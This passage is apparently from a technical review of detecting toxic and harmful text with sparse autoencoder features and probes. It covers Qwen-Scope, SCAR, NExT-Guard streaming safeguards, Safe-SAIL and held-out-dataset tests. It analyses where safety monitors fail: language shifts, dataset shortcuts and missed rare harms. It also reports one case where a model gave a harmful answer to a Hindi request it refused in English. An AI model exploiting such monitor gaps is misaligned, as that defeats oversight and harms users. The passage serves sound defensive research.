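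The top ten features selected separately for each language showed a similar pattern. They overlapped most between European languages and least between distant ones, and the overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Gallifant and colleagues had found the same link between shared features and transfer in a smaller set of languages.

Each language's transfer score comes from the layer that did best on that language's test texts. An operator with labels only in English could not choose the layer this way, so the average over all languages at a fixed layer is a better guide to the score they could expect.

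The sources of the texts also differ by language. TextDetox (2024), the project that compiled the corpus, took English texts from a collection by Google's Jigsaw unit, Ukrainian texts from Twitter, and Amharic texts from a hate speech dataset. A feature selected on English comments may fail on Amharic texts because of the language, the source, or a different idea of what counts as toxic.

The scores of classifiers trained directly on the corpus give some idea of how hard each language is. TextDetox fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on two versions of its data. The table gives F1 scores from TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 9 languages* (2024) and *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025), next to the Qwen Team's description of transfer from English.

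| Language | Trained classifier, 2024 | Trained classifier, 2025 | English SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.965 | 0.923 | Strong |
| Russian | 0.979 | 0.953 | Strong |
| French | Not covered | 0.924 | Strong |
| Chinese | 0.732 | 0.918 | Weaker |
| Arabic | 0.778 | 0.663 | Weaker |
| Amharic | 0.778 | 0.558 | Weakest |

The 2025 version is probably the closer comparison, because it includes the Italian, French, Tatar and Japanese texts that the Qwen Team also used. Even the trained classifier did poorly in Arabic and Amharic, so unclear labels or the models' weak command of these languages may explain part of the loss. But the trained classifier reached 0.918 in Chinese, which suggests that toxic and non-toxic Chinese texts can be told apart and that the English features miss much of what makes a Chinese text toxic.

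### How many labelled texts the selection needs

The Qwen Team repeated the selection with fewer labelled texts. With 10% of the data, presumably 200 toxic and 200 clean texts per language, the rule kept about 99% of its original F1, averaged over the 13 languages. A small share of the data was also enough to produce lists of selected features similar to those from the full data.

A simple calculation shows why so few texts can be enough. Suppose a useless feature fires on half of all texts, toxic or clean. With 200 texts of each kind, chance typically produces a gap of about 5 percentage points between the two firing rates. Among 65,000 such features, the largest gap from chance would be roughly 20 points, so a feature with a true gap of 80 points would still be easy to find. With only 20 texts of each kind, the largest gap from chance could reach almost 70 points, and the selection would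 become unreliable.

If the best feature in a language has a true gap of only 30 points, selecting features would take more texts than in English. An average over 13 languages can hide such differences.

The team presents this efficiency as a reason to use SAE features directly instead of training another classifier, but it did not train a dense probe or any other classifier on the same texts. Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from SAE probes when labels were scarce, so a dense probe might also do well with 400 texts. *Qwen-Scope* leaves combining its features with probes to future work.

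The TextDetox classifiers' scores don't show how well a dense probe on Qwen3-8B would do, because the classifiers are fully fine-tuned and can learn much more from the labels than a probe can. TextDetox also used a different test set and apparently averaged its scores over toxic and clean texts. It is unclear whether the 2024 classifier's final training data included the test texts. The English score of 0.965 still suggests that scores above 0.90 are possible on this task.

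### Rude comments and harmful responses

The corpus is a favourable test for a rule with few features. TextDetox compiled it for a competition in which programs rewrite toxic sentences in neutral language. The competition's page, PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), restricts the task to explicit toxicity, such as obscene and rude words, and excludes sarcasm and passive aggression. The corpus's labels may be somewhat broader, since they come from many datasets.

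A feature for insults or swear words could do well on such texts but would be little help in catching a polite, well-organised answer that explains how to make a weapon. Comparing the rule with a list of rude words would show how much of its performance depends on vocabulary, but the Qwen Team did not include this comparison.

The rule could also flag a harmless response that quotes an insult to explain why it is offensive. The selection data would need to include such examples to show which features activate on them.

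Another experiment in *Qwen-Scope* shows that a feature can be broader than it first appears. The Qwen Team looked for features of endless repetition, a fault in some model responses, and found features that rose sharply during the fault and stayed near zero in ordinary responses. But the same features also fired strongly when Qwen3-8B correctly repeated a user's question or copied the answer choices of a multiple-choice test. The comparison with ordinary responses had not revealed this because those responses contained little harmless repetition.

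*Qwen-Scope* selected its toxicity features on base models, but the responses a developer wants to monitor usually come from a chat model. Of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope*, only Qwen3.5-27B has SAEs trained on the activations of its chat version. A developer would have to use labelled responses to check that the features still respond to the same texts after chat training.

### Training a feature to represent toxicity

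The Qwen Team's rule works only if ordinary SAE training has produced a suitable feature. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) point out in *SCAR* that nothing guarantees this. They therefore reserved one feature for toxicity and trained it with labels.

Their SAE has 24,576 features and takes its input from the 25th block of Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta. It encodes the output of the block's feed-forward module, one of the components that add to the residual stream. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

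$$L = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2} + \text{CE}\big(\text{sigmoid}(h_0),\, y\big), \qquad h_0 = w_0 \cdot x + b_0$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error, scaled by the size of the activation. In the second, $h_0$ is the pre-activation of the reserved feature and $y$ is the text's toxicity, from 0 to 1. The sigmoid function converts $h_0$ into a number between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy, CE, is lowest when this number matches $y$. Every token, including harmless words in a toxic sentence, receives the label of the whole text. Härle and colleagues expect the effect of such words to average out over many texts.

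The SAE's training data was RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, with toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API. An ordinary SAE, trained on the same data without the second term, served as a comparison. As texts became more toxic, the value of the reserved feature rose steadily, while the ordinary SAE's best feature changed only slightly. The reserved feature showed the same trend on ToxicChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations not used in training.

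Härle and colleagues also counted how many nodes a decision tree needed to reach an F1 of 0.9. Trees that could use the reserved feature needed up to 98% fewer nodes. The researchers measured F1 on the same datasets they used to fit the trees, so the result shows that the information is concentrated in one feature, but not how well a detector would work on new texts.

The comparison with an ordinary SAE may also exaggerate the need for labels. Härle and colleagues let 2,048 features be active at each token, about one in twelve, compared with 50 or 100 in *Qwen-Scope*. An SAE with so many active features can more easily spread a concept across several of them. In the Qwen Team's English results, a few features from an SAE trained without labels detected explicit toxicity well. Labels may be more useful for concepts such as harmful intent, for which Google DeepMind found no adequate single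 feature.

The second term of SCAR's loss is the loss of a logistic regression on the reserved feature's activation, so that feature is close to a dense probe trained inside an SAE. The labels shape all 4,096 of its weights, whereas a single feature from *Qwen-Scope* had its direction before anyone supplied a toxicity label. Like a dense probe, the SCAR feature can learn accidental patterns in the data. It can also reproduce errors made by the Perspective API, which supplied the scores.

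The developer doesn't have to search for the feature to monitor, but its name describes only what the labels were meant to measure. Adding a concept or changing the definition of toxicity requires retraining the SAE, whereas the Qwen Team's method only requires selecting features again. Härle and colleagues left training several such features at once to future work.

Härle and colleagues did not compare the reserved feature with an ordinary dense probe. A developer who only needs detection could fit the logistic regression directly, without the SAE. The SAE is more useful when the developer also wants to change what the model writes, because its decoder turns a change in the feature into a change in the activation. Härle and colleagues multiplied the feature's pre-activation by a large negative factor, which reduced the toxicity of Llama's continuations by about 15% on average and by up to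 30% for highly toxic prompts.

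## NExT-Guard and the detection of harmful responses as they are written

Most of the classifiers discussed so far classify users' prompts or online comments. NExT-Guard, which Fang and colleagues published in March 2026, also classifies language models' responses. It scores a response one token at a time, so a program can cut off a harmful answer partway through. A conventional safeguard model classifies a response only after it is finished. If a product displays tokens as they are generated, the user has already seen the harmful part by then.

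Developers can also train a streaming safeguard on labels for individual tokens. These labels are expensive, and people often disagree about them because whether a word is harmful depends on its context. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced a dataset of 29,000 prompt–response pairs with such labels to train a monitor called SCM. NExT-Guard needs only one label for each conversation.

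### Which model reads the response

NExT-Guard involves two language models. One writes the response, and the other, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, is a safeguard model that normally reads a finished conversation and then writes a verdict. NExT-Guard uses the activations that the safeguard model computes while reading each token, instead of its verdict. It does not use the activations of the model that wrote the response.

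An operator can therefore monitor a model without access to its activations, but has to run a second model with 8 billion parameters alongside it. Features from a middle layer work well, so the operator could stop the safeguard model about halfway through its layers and save roughly half the computation. Some developers use linear probes on the generating model itself in production, which avoids running a second model.

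The test responses come from public datasets, so they were complete before the safeguard model processed them. This should not distort the scores, because the activation at each token does not depend on later tokens.

It is unclear whether the detector also uses features from the prompt's tokens, which could cause false alarms on refusals. Fang and colleagues' main description of the method pools features over the response's tokens only, but an appendix describes keeping the tokens of both the prompt and the response. They do not report results for refusals separately, so the size of this problem is unknown.

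### From labelled conversations to a token score

To build the detector, Fang and colleagues max-pool the SAE's features over complete conversations labelled safe or unsafe, rank them by standardised mean difference and typically keep the top 32. Each feature's ranking score becomes its weight. While another model writes a response, the detector calculates a risk score at each token $t$:

$$c_t = \sum_{j \in S} s_j\, f_j(x_t)$$

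Here $S$ is the set of selected features, $s_j$ is the ranking score of feature $j$, and $f_j(x_t)$ is that feature's value at the current token. The program stops the response when $c_t$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose two features have weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and the threshold is 3. If their values at one token are 2 and 1, the score is 2.1 and the response continues. If their values at a later token are 3 and 2, the score is 3.4 and the response stops. Moderate values of several features can add up to stop a response, but one very faint value is not enough. *Qwen-Scope*'s OR-rule, by contrast, flags a text as soon as any selected feature fires.

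Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't adjust weights step by step to reduce an error, as ordinary training does. But the labelled conversations still determine which features the detector uses and their weights, so it can reflect the labellers' definition of harm and any accidental patterns in the data.

The weights also don't adjust for differences in scale between features. The detector multiplies each feature's value by its ranking score, which has no unit, and some features have much larger values than others. Suppose one feature averages 40 on unsafe texts and 20 on safe ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Another averages 4 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Both have a ranking score of 1 and separate the texts equally well, but the first contributes ten times as much to the total. Dividing each value by the feature's standard deviation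 would correct this. The method also counts near-duplicate features separately, which gives extra weight to any concept that several features represent.

### Two variants and an unclear autoencoder

Fang and colleagues report results for NExT-Guard and for a variant marked with an asterisk. NExT-Guard combines features using the weighted sum, while the variant uses a random forest with up to 10,000 features.

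Fang and colleagues are less clear about which SAE they used. In the abstract, they describe SAEs that other developers had already trained on publicly available base models, and in the introduction they say that NExT-Guard does not require training an SAE from scratch. But when they describe their experiments, they say they trained an SAE on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen.

An SAE trained on the safeguard model's own activations may represent harm better than a general-purpose one, much as finetuning on chat data improved Google DeepMind's feature probes. If the main results come from such an SAE, a public one may not do as well. An operator who had to train an SAE would also lose much of the benefit that "training-free" implies.

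### Scores on responses and prompts

Fang and colleagues compared NExT-Guard with nine safeguards that read finished text and five that work while a response is being written. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful responses, as percentages.

| Safeguard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard, weighted sum | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| NExT-Guard, random forest | 83.3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
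| Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream, best streaming baseline | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen, best finished-text baseline | 63.7 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, source of the activations | 63.2 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 77.7 |

NExT-Guard's average is 7.3 points above the best streaming baseline and 6.3 above the best baseline for finished text. The entire lead comes from SafeRLHF. On the other two datasets, NExT-Guard averages about 82, compared with 84 for Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream and 85 for Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen.

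On BeaverTails, NExT-Guard scores lower than all five streaming baselines. On Aegis2.0, it is only 0.2 points ahead of the best one. Fang and colleagues give an uncertainty of roughly two to three points for most of these scores, so chance could partly explain the differences on BeaverTails and Aegis2.0, but not the 25-point difference on SafeRLHF.

NExT-Guard also has the highest average on prompts, 90.8, compared with 84.4 for the best streaming baseline and 88.6 for WildGuard, the best baseline for finished text. Again, most of its gain over Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, the safeguard model it uses, comes from one dataset, Aegis, where NExT-Guard scores 88.9 and Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen scores 75.0. Its advantage is less than three points on each of the other two prompt datasets. WildGuard scores 87.9 on Aegis, so a safeguard can also do well there without SAE features.

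One of the prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of prompts with clearly unsafe intent, so it tests recall but gives little information about false alarms. If it contains no harmless prompts, NExT-Guard's F1 of 99.5 corresponds to a recall of 99%, and a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 100.

Fang and colleagues don't report recall or the false positive rate for these comparisons. If half of the Aegis2.0 responses were unsafe, for example, an F1 of 82.9 could mean that the detector caught 83% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 17% of the safe ones.

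### What could explain the SafeRLHF result

All 14 baseline safeguards score poorly on SafeRLHF, between 41.5 and 63.7. Flagging every response would score 66.7 on a dataset that was half unsafe. The same safeguards generally do much better on BeaverTails, which suggests that SafeRLHF's labels or responses don't match what they learned to detect.

#### The calibration data

NExT-Guard may have had an advantage here. Fang and colleagues took its labelled conversations from the training splits of existing safety datasets, which they do not name. If SafeRLHF was among them, NExT-Guard could have learned that dataset's definition of harm, while the baselines kept the definitions from their original training. The comparison would then be in-distribution for NExT-Guard but possibly not for the baselines.

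Another experiment supports this explanation. Fang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a model not specifically trained as a safeguard. With features from a middle or late layer, its F1 was between 80 and 85 on each of SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and Aegis2.0. On SafeRLHF, that is at least 16 points higher than any baseline.

Fang and colleagues interpret the main result as evidence that safeguard models contain more information about risk than their verdicts reflect. The result for Qwen3-8B suggests that much of the advantage comes from features in an ordinary language model, combined with calibration labels that match the test data. Both explanations could be partly right. Repeating the experiment without any SafeRLHF data in the calibration set would show how much the labels contribute.

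Fang and colleagues say the method is robust to the choice of calibration data, but they do not report an experiment that varies it. The drop on BeaverTails is also inconclusive about robustness. If the calibration data included BeaverTails, the labels from that dataset had less room to improve NExT-Guard's score, because the Qwen3Guard baselines already scored about 84 on it.

#### The threshold

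Fang and colleagues describe the threshold as a setting that balances missed harm against false alarms. They do not report its value, how they chose it, or whether it was the same for every dataset. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset based on its test score would inflate the results. The streaming baselines, by contrast, used their default settings.

A single low threshold could produce a similar pattern, catching more of the SafeRLHF responses that the baselines miss while adding false alarms on BeaverTails. But flagging every response would reach an F1 of 88.8 only if about 80% of the responses were unsafe. Unless SafeRLHF's test set is that unbalanced, the selected features must separate its safe and unsafe responses fairly well.

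#### The missing dense probe

Two further baselines would make the result easier to interpret. One would apply a new cutoff, chosen on NExT-Guard's calibration data, to the probability that Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen assigns to an unsafe verdict. If this raised the F1 on SafeRLHF to nearly 89, the original cutoff would explain the model's lower score.

The other would be a dense probe, trained on the same conversations with raw activations from the same layer. Some of the streaming baselines also use a model's internal state, including SCM and the plug-in detector developed at Alibaba and described in *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025). But they differ from NExT-Guard in their training data and design as well as in not using an SAE, so NExT-Guard's lead over them is weak evidence that SAE features work better than raw activations.

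### Feature number, combination and layer

Fang and colleagues do not report how performance changes with the number of features. Comparing the weighted sum with the random forest cannot isolate the effect of that number, because the two detectors also combine features differently. However, the detector with access to thousands more features did no better.

The random forest needs a label for every token, which the data do not provide, so Fang and colleagues create these labels automatically. They first treat each feature as a detector that flags a response if the feature fires at any token, and rank the features by F1. They then label a token unsafe if the whole response is unsafe and at least one of the top three features fires at that token. The random forest learns to predict these labels from the 10,000 features with the highest F1.

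The forest therefore learns mainly to reproduce three features. It can use the others to detect when those three are likely to be wrong, but a token is labelled unsafe in training only if one of the three fires on it, so harmful passages where none of them fires are labelled safe. The forest's average of 82.0 suggests that very few features may be enough for much of the performance. A direct test of one, three, ten and 32 features would be more convincing.

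The two variants are within one point of each other on BeaverTails and Aegis2.0, but the weighted sum is 5.5 points ahead on SafeRLHF. Fang and colleagues conclude from the overall similarity that the features matter more than how they are combined. They also suggest giving the forest information from neighbouring tokens, since it now treats each token separately. Using earlier tokens would be straightforward, but using later ones would delay the decision until the monitored model had written them.

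The choice of layer had a larger effect. Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by roughly 20 points on average across the three datasets, and layer 27 did about as well as layer 18. Like the results for *Qwen-Scope*, this suggests that early layers do not represent harm in a form that a few features can capture.

### Single features for one kind of harm

Fang and colleagues also tested individual features as detectors of specific categories of harm, using four from Aegis2.0: violence, sexual content, privacy and criminal planning. They set a threshold on each feature's value and calculated precision and recall for each category.

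Features with higher ranking scores tended to have both higher precision and higher recall, which supports the ranking method. Fang and colleagues show this in a scatter plot without giving values, so an operator cannot tell how many privacy violations, for example, the best single feature would miss. Precision is also hard to compare between categories when some are much rarer than others.

The ranking itself can overlook features for rare harms. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on every privacy violation and 0 on all other texts, and privacy violations make up 5% of the unsafe texts. Its standardised mean difference is

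$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.23$$

A general feature with the value 1 on 60% of unsafe texts and 20% of safe ones has a standardised mean difference of about 0.45, almost twice as high, although it makes many mistakes. With only 32 places on the list, such features could displace a perfect detector of a rare harm. A developer could avoid this by selecting some features separately for each category, but this would require category labels.

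### When the alarm comes

A detector that scores well on whole responses may still stop them at the wrong point. To test this, Fang and colleagues selected 300 responses in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Human annotators marked the unsafe tokens, and the researchers treated the first one as the correct stopping point. They then recorded how far into each response, as a share of its length, NExT-Guard, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM first raised an alarm.

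NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed similarly to the annotators'. The other two more often stopped responses near the beginning, before the unsafe content appeared. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to individual keywords. In their examples, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream reacts too early even when it receives only the response, so the prompt cannot be the sole cause.

Matching distributions do not guarantee correct timing in individual responses. Suppose harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another. A detector that stops the first at 80% and the second at 20% produces the same distribution as the annotators but is wrong both times. A better measure would be the number of tokens between the stopping point and the first unsafe token in each response, along with the share of responses that the detector did not stop in time.

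The test also favours clear cases. When a response explains a dangerous procedure step by step, each sentence may look harmless on its own, and annotators might disagree about where the harm begins. All 300 responses contained unsafe passages, so the test does not measure how often NExT-Guard would interrupt a harmless answer.

### How safety features get their names

Fang and colleagues illustrate a few features with examples of the tokens that activate them. An operator who wants to explain every alarm needs a name for each feature in the detector and some idea of how reliable that name is. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed an automated way to name safety features and check the names. They applied it to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and named 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

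#### Finding and describing the features

Weng and colleagues first looked for features that may concern safety. They collected queries about a harmful concept and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible, which produced 10,000 pairs. They then kept features that fired on enough of the original queries and on relatively few of the rewritten ones.

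For example, if a feature fires on 60 of 100 queries about violence and on 15 of the rewritten versions, its recall is 60% and its precision is 60 out of 75, or 80%. Because the two versions are similar, a feature for question marks or formatting would usually fire on both and have a precision of about 50%. NExT-Guard compares unrelated safe and unsafe conversations, so it lacks this protection against such features.

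NExT-Guard then runs the SAE over 200,000 texts, about a quarter of them risky. For each feature, a reasoning model receives examples at several activation levels, from weak to strong, and writes a short description. One description is "human trafficking".

#### Testing the descriptions

Another language model tests a description by using it to predict where the feature will fire in a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Predicting a value for every token takes a lot of computation, so Weng and colleagues divided each text into eight segments and asked only whether the feature would fire in each one. This reduced the computation by about 55%, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the token-by-token method.

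The quality of the descriptions depended heavily on the model that wrote them:

| Model writing the descriptions | Average correlation | Descriptions scoring above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.325 | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.286 | 71.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.186 | 43.1% |

Weng and colleagues treat descriptions with scores above 0.2 as understandable to people. This threshold is low, since even a correlation of 0.325 means that the predictions account for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's values. To check the automatic scores, the researchers also had human annotators label activations for 200 randomly selected features, but a description with a reliable score can still be poor.

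A feature's name can describe roughly when the feature fires without showing which cases it misses. Weng and colleagues tested three features associated with pornographic websites by asking the model about 20 web addresses, 50 times each. The features generally fired on sites that the model identified as pornographic. But they hardly responded to OnlyFans, which the model confidently described as an adult site, so a detector based on them would have missed it.

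A more serious failure occurred with a request about selling a child for sexual exploitation. In English, the relevant features fired and the model refused. In Hindi, one feature for sexual exploitation and human trafficking fell from 0.62 to 0, two related features became weaker, and the model gave a harmful answer. A detector that relied on these features in the generating model could fail in the same cases where the model fails to refuse. A separate safeguard model, such as the one NExT-Guard uses, might help if it understands the language better.

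#### Choosing an autoencoder with safety features

The number of features an SAE can use at each token also affects how many safety features it learns. Weng and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of one component in the model's middle layer. An SAE with 20 active features per token produced 366 safety features. One with 200 produced 1,160, but their descriptions scored lower on average. One with 2,000 produced no features that met the criteria for safety, although it rebuilt the activations far more accurately than the SAE with 200, with an error of 0.0004 instead of 0.0191. A developer may therefore have to choose between more detailed coverage and features that are easier to describe.

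### From text a model reads to text it writes

NExT-Guard uses a separate safeguard model to read responses. An operator could avoid running a second model by using the features of the model that writes the responses. A detector trained on finished texts would then have to work on that model's own responses, which may differ from the training texts in style and content.

Mallagundla and Patel tested this with detectors that assign one of seven business topics to each token. They trained the detectors on 7,000 conversations that another model had written. They then had Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B answer 1,000 test prompts and ran the same detectors on the activations produced during generation.

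When the researchers selected features using topic labels, or separately for each token, the detectors assigned 90–98% of the generated tokens to a topic the user had asked about. Detectors that used the features that were most active overall were less reliable. With Gemma 3 4B, one such detector assigned 96.3% of tokens to a requested topic in the synthetic responses but only 69.4% in the model's own responses.

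These figures measure consistency with the prompt, because the generated responses had no labels for individual tokens. When Mallagundla and Patel removed the passage on one requested topic from synthetic responses, the detectors assigned only 1–4% of tokens to that topic on average, so they were not simply guessing from the topics in the prompt, which could also have produced good scores. Harm detectors may not transfer equally well, since a polite refusal and a harmful answer can share a topic.

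Mallagundla and Patel also trained detectors on raw activations. These detectors were about as accurate as the ones trained on selected SAE features, but larger. For Gemma 3 4B, the detectors with a fixed set of selected features had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, and those with raw activations had 7.6 to 20.7 million.

The difference in size comes from the number of inputs. Raw activations from ten layers supply 25,600 numbers per token, compared with 1,500 selected features. The SAE detectors also need the encoder rows that compute those features, which add 3.84 million parameters. With these included, the raw-activation detectors are between 1.3 and 3.5 times as large, depending on the type of detector:

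| Detector for Gemma 3 4B | SAE features, including encoder rows | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 5.9 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional network | 7.4 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 5.2 million | 7.6 million |

Mallagundla and Patel did not test smaller detectors on raw activations, for example with fewer layers or with each activation compressed to 150 numbers. Their results show that SAE features can keep a detector small without much loss of accuracy, but a small detector on raw activations might also be accurate.

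## Tests on datasets and wordings the classifier has not seen

Researchers often test a harm classifier on a random split, pooling examples from several datasets, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The training and test sets then both contain examples from every dataset, and examples from the same dataset share features such as a typical length, a template or a usual way of opening a request. Many safety datasets also contain only harmful or only harmless examples, so a classifier that just recognises the dataset can get nearly every label right.

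Suppose one dataset contains only harmful questions and another only harmless instructions. A classifier that separates questions from instructions has an AUROC of 1.0 on any random split of the two, but it misses every harmful instruction in a third dataset. Collecting more examples from the original datasets would not help, because the same cue would still separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

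The loss on new data can be almost this large in practice, as Wang, Wei and colleagues found in *False Sense of Security* (2025). They trained simple classifiers on the raw activations of seven open models to separate harmful prompts from the everyday instructions in Alpaca. On unseen prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful requests, recall was between 0% and 43%. It was lowest, at most 15%, for classifiers whose harmful training prompts came from a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions. AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions, like much of Alpaca, so these classifiers may have learned little more than to tell questions from instructions.

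To test what the classifiers responded to, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of some prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A classifier on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the altered AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the classifier flagged only 4%, so it had relied heavily on phrasing.

### Holding out whole datasets

Wang and colleagues did not use an SAE. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested both raw activations and SAE features with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Fomin trained a classifier on all datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

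The benchmark contains 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a user asks the model to process, such as an email. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones.

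All the classifiers judge prompts, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the user's message. The raw activations come from layer 31, the final layer. The SAE features come from layer 27, the deepest layer for which Fomin had a ready-made SAE. This SAE has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active on a typical token. The SAE classifier is a logistic regression on all 131,072 features, so the experiment does not test a small set of features.

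The classifier using raw activations had an AUROC of 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on held-out datasets, so wrongly ranked pairs rose from about 4 to 88 per 1,000. The classifier using SAE features did worse on held-out datasets, with an AUROC of 0.838, or 162 wrongly ranked pairs per 1,000. Fomin does not give its AUROC on random splits, so it is unclear whether its performance fell more than that of the raw-activation classifier or was already lower on random splits.

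Both held-out figures pool the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, harmless prompts in its test set can score above malicious prompts in the other's, even when each classifier ranks its own test set well. The pooled AUROC therefore falls when scores shift between datasets, as well as when the classifiers get worse at separating malicious prompts from harmless ones.

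#### Different layers and different datasets

The two AUROCs also come from different layers. Fomin gives no AUROC for raw activations at layer 27, but does report their accuracy on held-out datasets, which was 82.3%. Accuracy was 81.8% for raw activations at layer 31, the final layer, and 74.5% for SAE features at layer 27. The SAE features trail raw activations from their own layer by about as much as they trail those from the final layer, at least at a threshold of 0.5.

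Results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the datasets. Accuracy equals recall when every prompt in a dataset is malicious, and 100 minus the false positive rate when none is.

| Held-out dataset | Malicious prompts | Raw activations, layer 31 | SAE features, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1 | 26.1 |
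| LLMail, instructions hidden in emails | 100% | 71.4 | 58.4 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 100% | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| AdvBench, harmful requests | 100% | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| Enron, ordinary emails | 0% | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| Dolly, ordinary instructions | 0% | 99.6 | 99.8 |

Accuracy was higher with SAE features than with raw activations on nine of the 17 datasets. Average accuracy was seven points higher with raw activations, but roughly five of those points come from BIPIA, the largest dataset. Results on BIPIA are also unusually sensitive to the choice of layer. With raw activations, accuracy was 59.9% at layer 27 and 14.2% at layer 25.

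Which method is more accurate also depends on the model. On Gemma-3-27B, SAE features reached 76.2% accuracy on held-out datasets, compared with 68.3% for raw activations. The raw activations had an AUROC of 0.920, which is high for such a low accuracy, so a threshold of 0.5 probably suited the new datasets badly. The SAE's advantage may therefore come from where its scores fell relative to the threshold rather than from better ranking. On Llama-3.3-70B, raw activations were slightly more accurate at the same layer (83.0% compared with 81.2%).

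### Dataset shortcuts among the features

SAE features carry a great deal of information about which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin trained a classifier to name a prompt's dataset from its SAE features, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. The same test on raw activations gave 86.4% at layer 27 and 89.1% at layer 31. Encoding the activations therefore does not remove this information, and may make it easier for a linear classifier to use.

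To find the features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight when dataset $i$ was missing from training, $w_j^{(-i)}$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value of $r_j$ near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If leaving out one dataset reduces a weight from 2.0 to 0.5, $r_j$ is at most 0.25. A negative value means that leaving out one of the datasets changes the feature from evidence of an attack to evidence of a harmless prompt, or the reverse.

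Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if $r_j$ was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights for each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. With the cutoff raised from 0.3 to 0.7, the Llama count rose from 7 to 28.

Six of the 14 shortcut features fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so selecting features by firing rate, as the Qwen Team did, could select these six. The weight of one feature that separated the classes well fell to 3% of its original value when a single dataset was left out.

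A low value does not prove that a feature is spurious, so someone still has to examine the texts on which the feature fires. For example, if only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that correctly detects them would lose most of its weight when that dataset is missing, because it would not help classify the remaining training data.

#### Removing the shortcuts

If these features caused the poor results on new datasets, removing them should improve them. On Llama, removing all 14 features lowered AUROC by about 0.001. On Gemma, removing the 22 shortcuts raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 percentage points. Fomin concludes that other features make up for the missing ones and does not claim that the shortcuts explain the gap.

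Removing information about datasets from raw activations did not work either. Fomin found the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's dataset and removed them before training the classifier. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effects on individual datasets were much larger, ranging from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer cannot remove the dataset information without also losing information about attacks.

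Changing the activations may be more promising. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and applied a dense probe at the end of that instruction. On nine held-out datasets, the instruction raised average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, which already did well. The labels "malicious" and "benign" worked hardly better than the meaningless labels "A" and "B". David and Fomin did not test SAE features this way.

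### Rewording prompts from a familiar source

A new dataset differs from the training data in many ways at once. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, isolated wording by rephrasing prompts from a single dataset while keeping each request essentially the same. Some rewordings added surrounding text, some changed the presentation and some made small local edits.

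They used 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safeguard models. To keep near-copies of test prompts out of the training set, they grouped duplicates and near-duplicates before splitting the data into 1,200 training, 300 validation and 300 test prompts. All reworded versions of a prompt stayed in the same set as the original.

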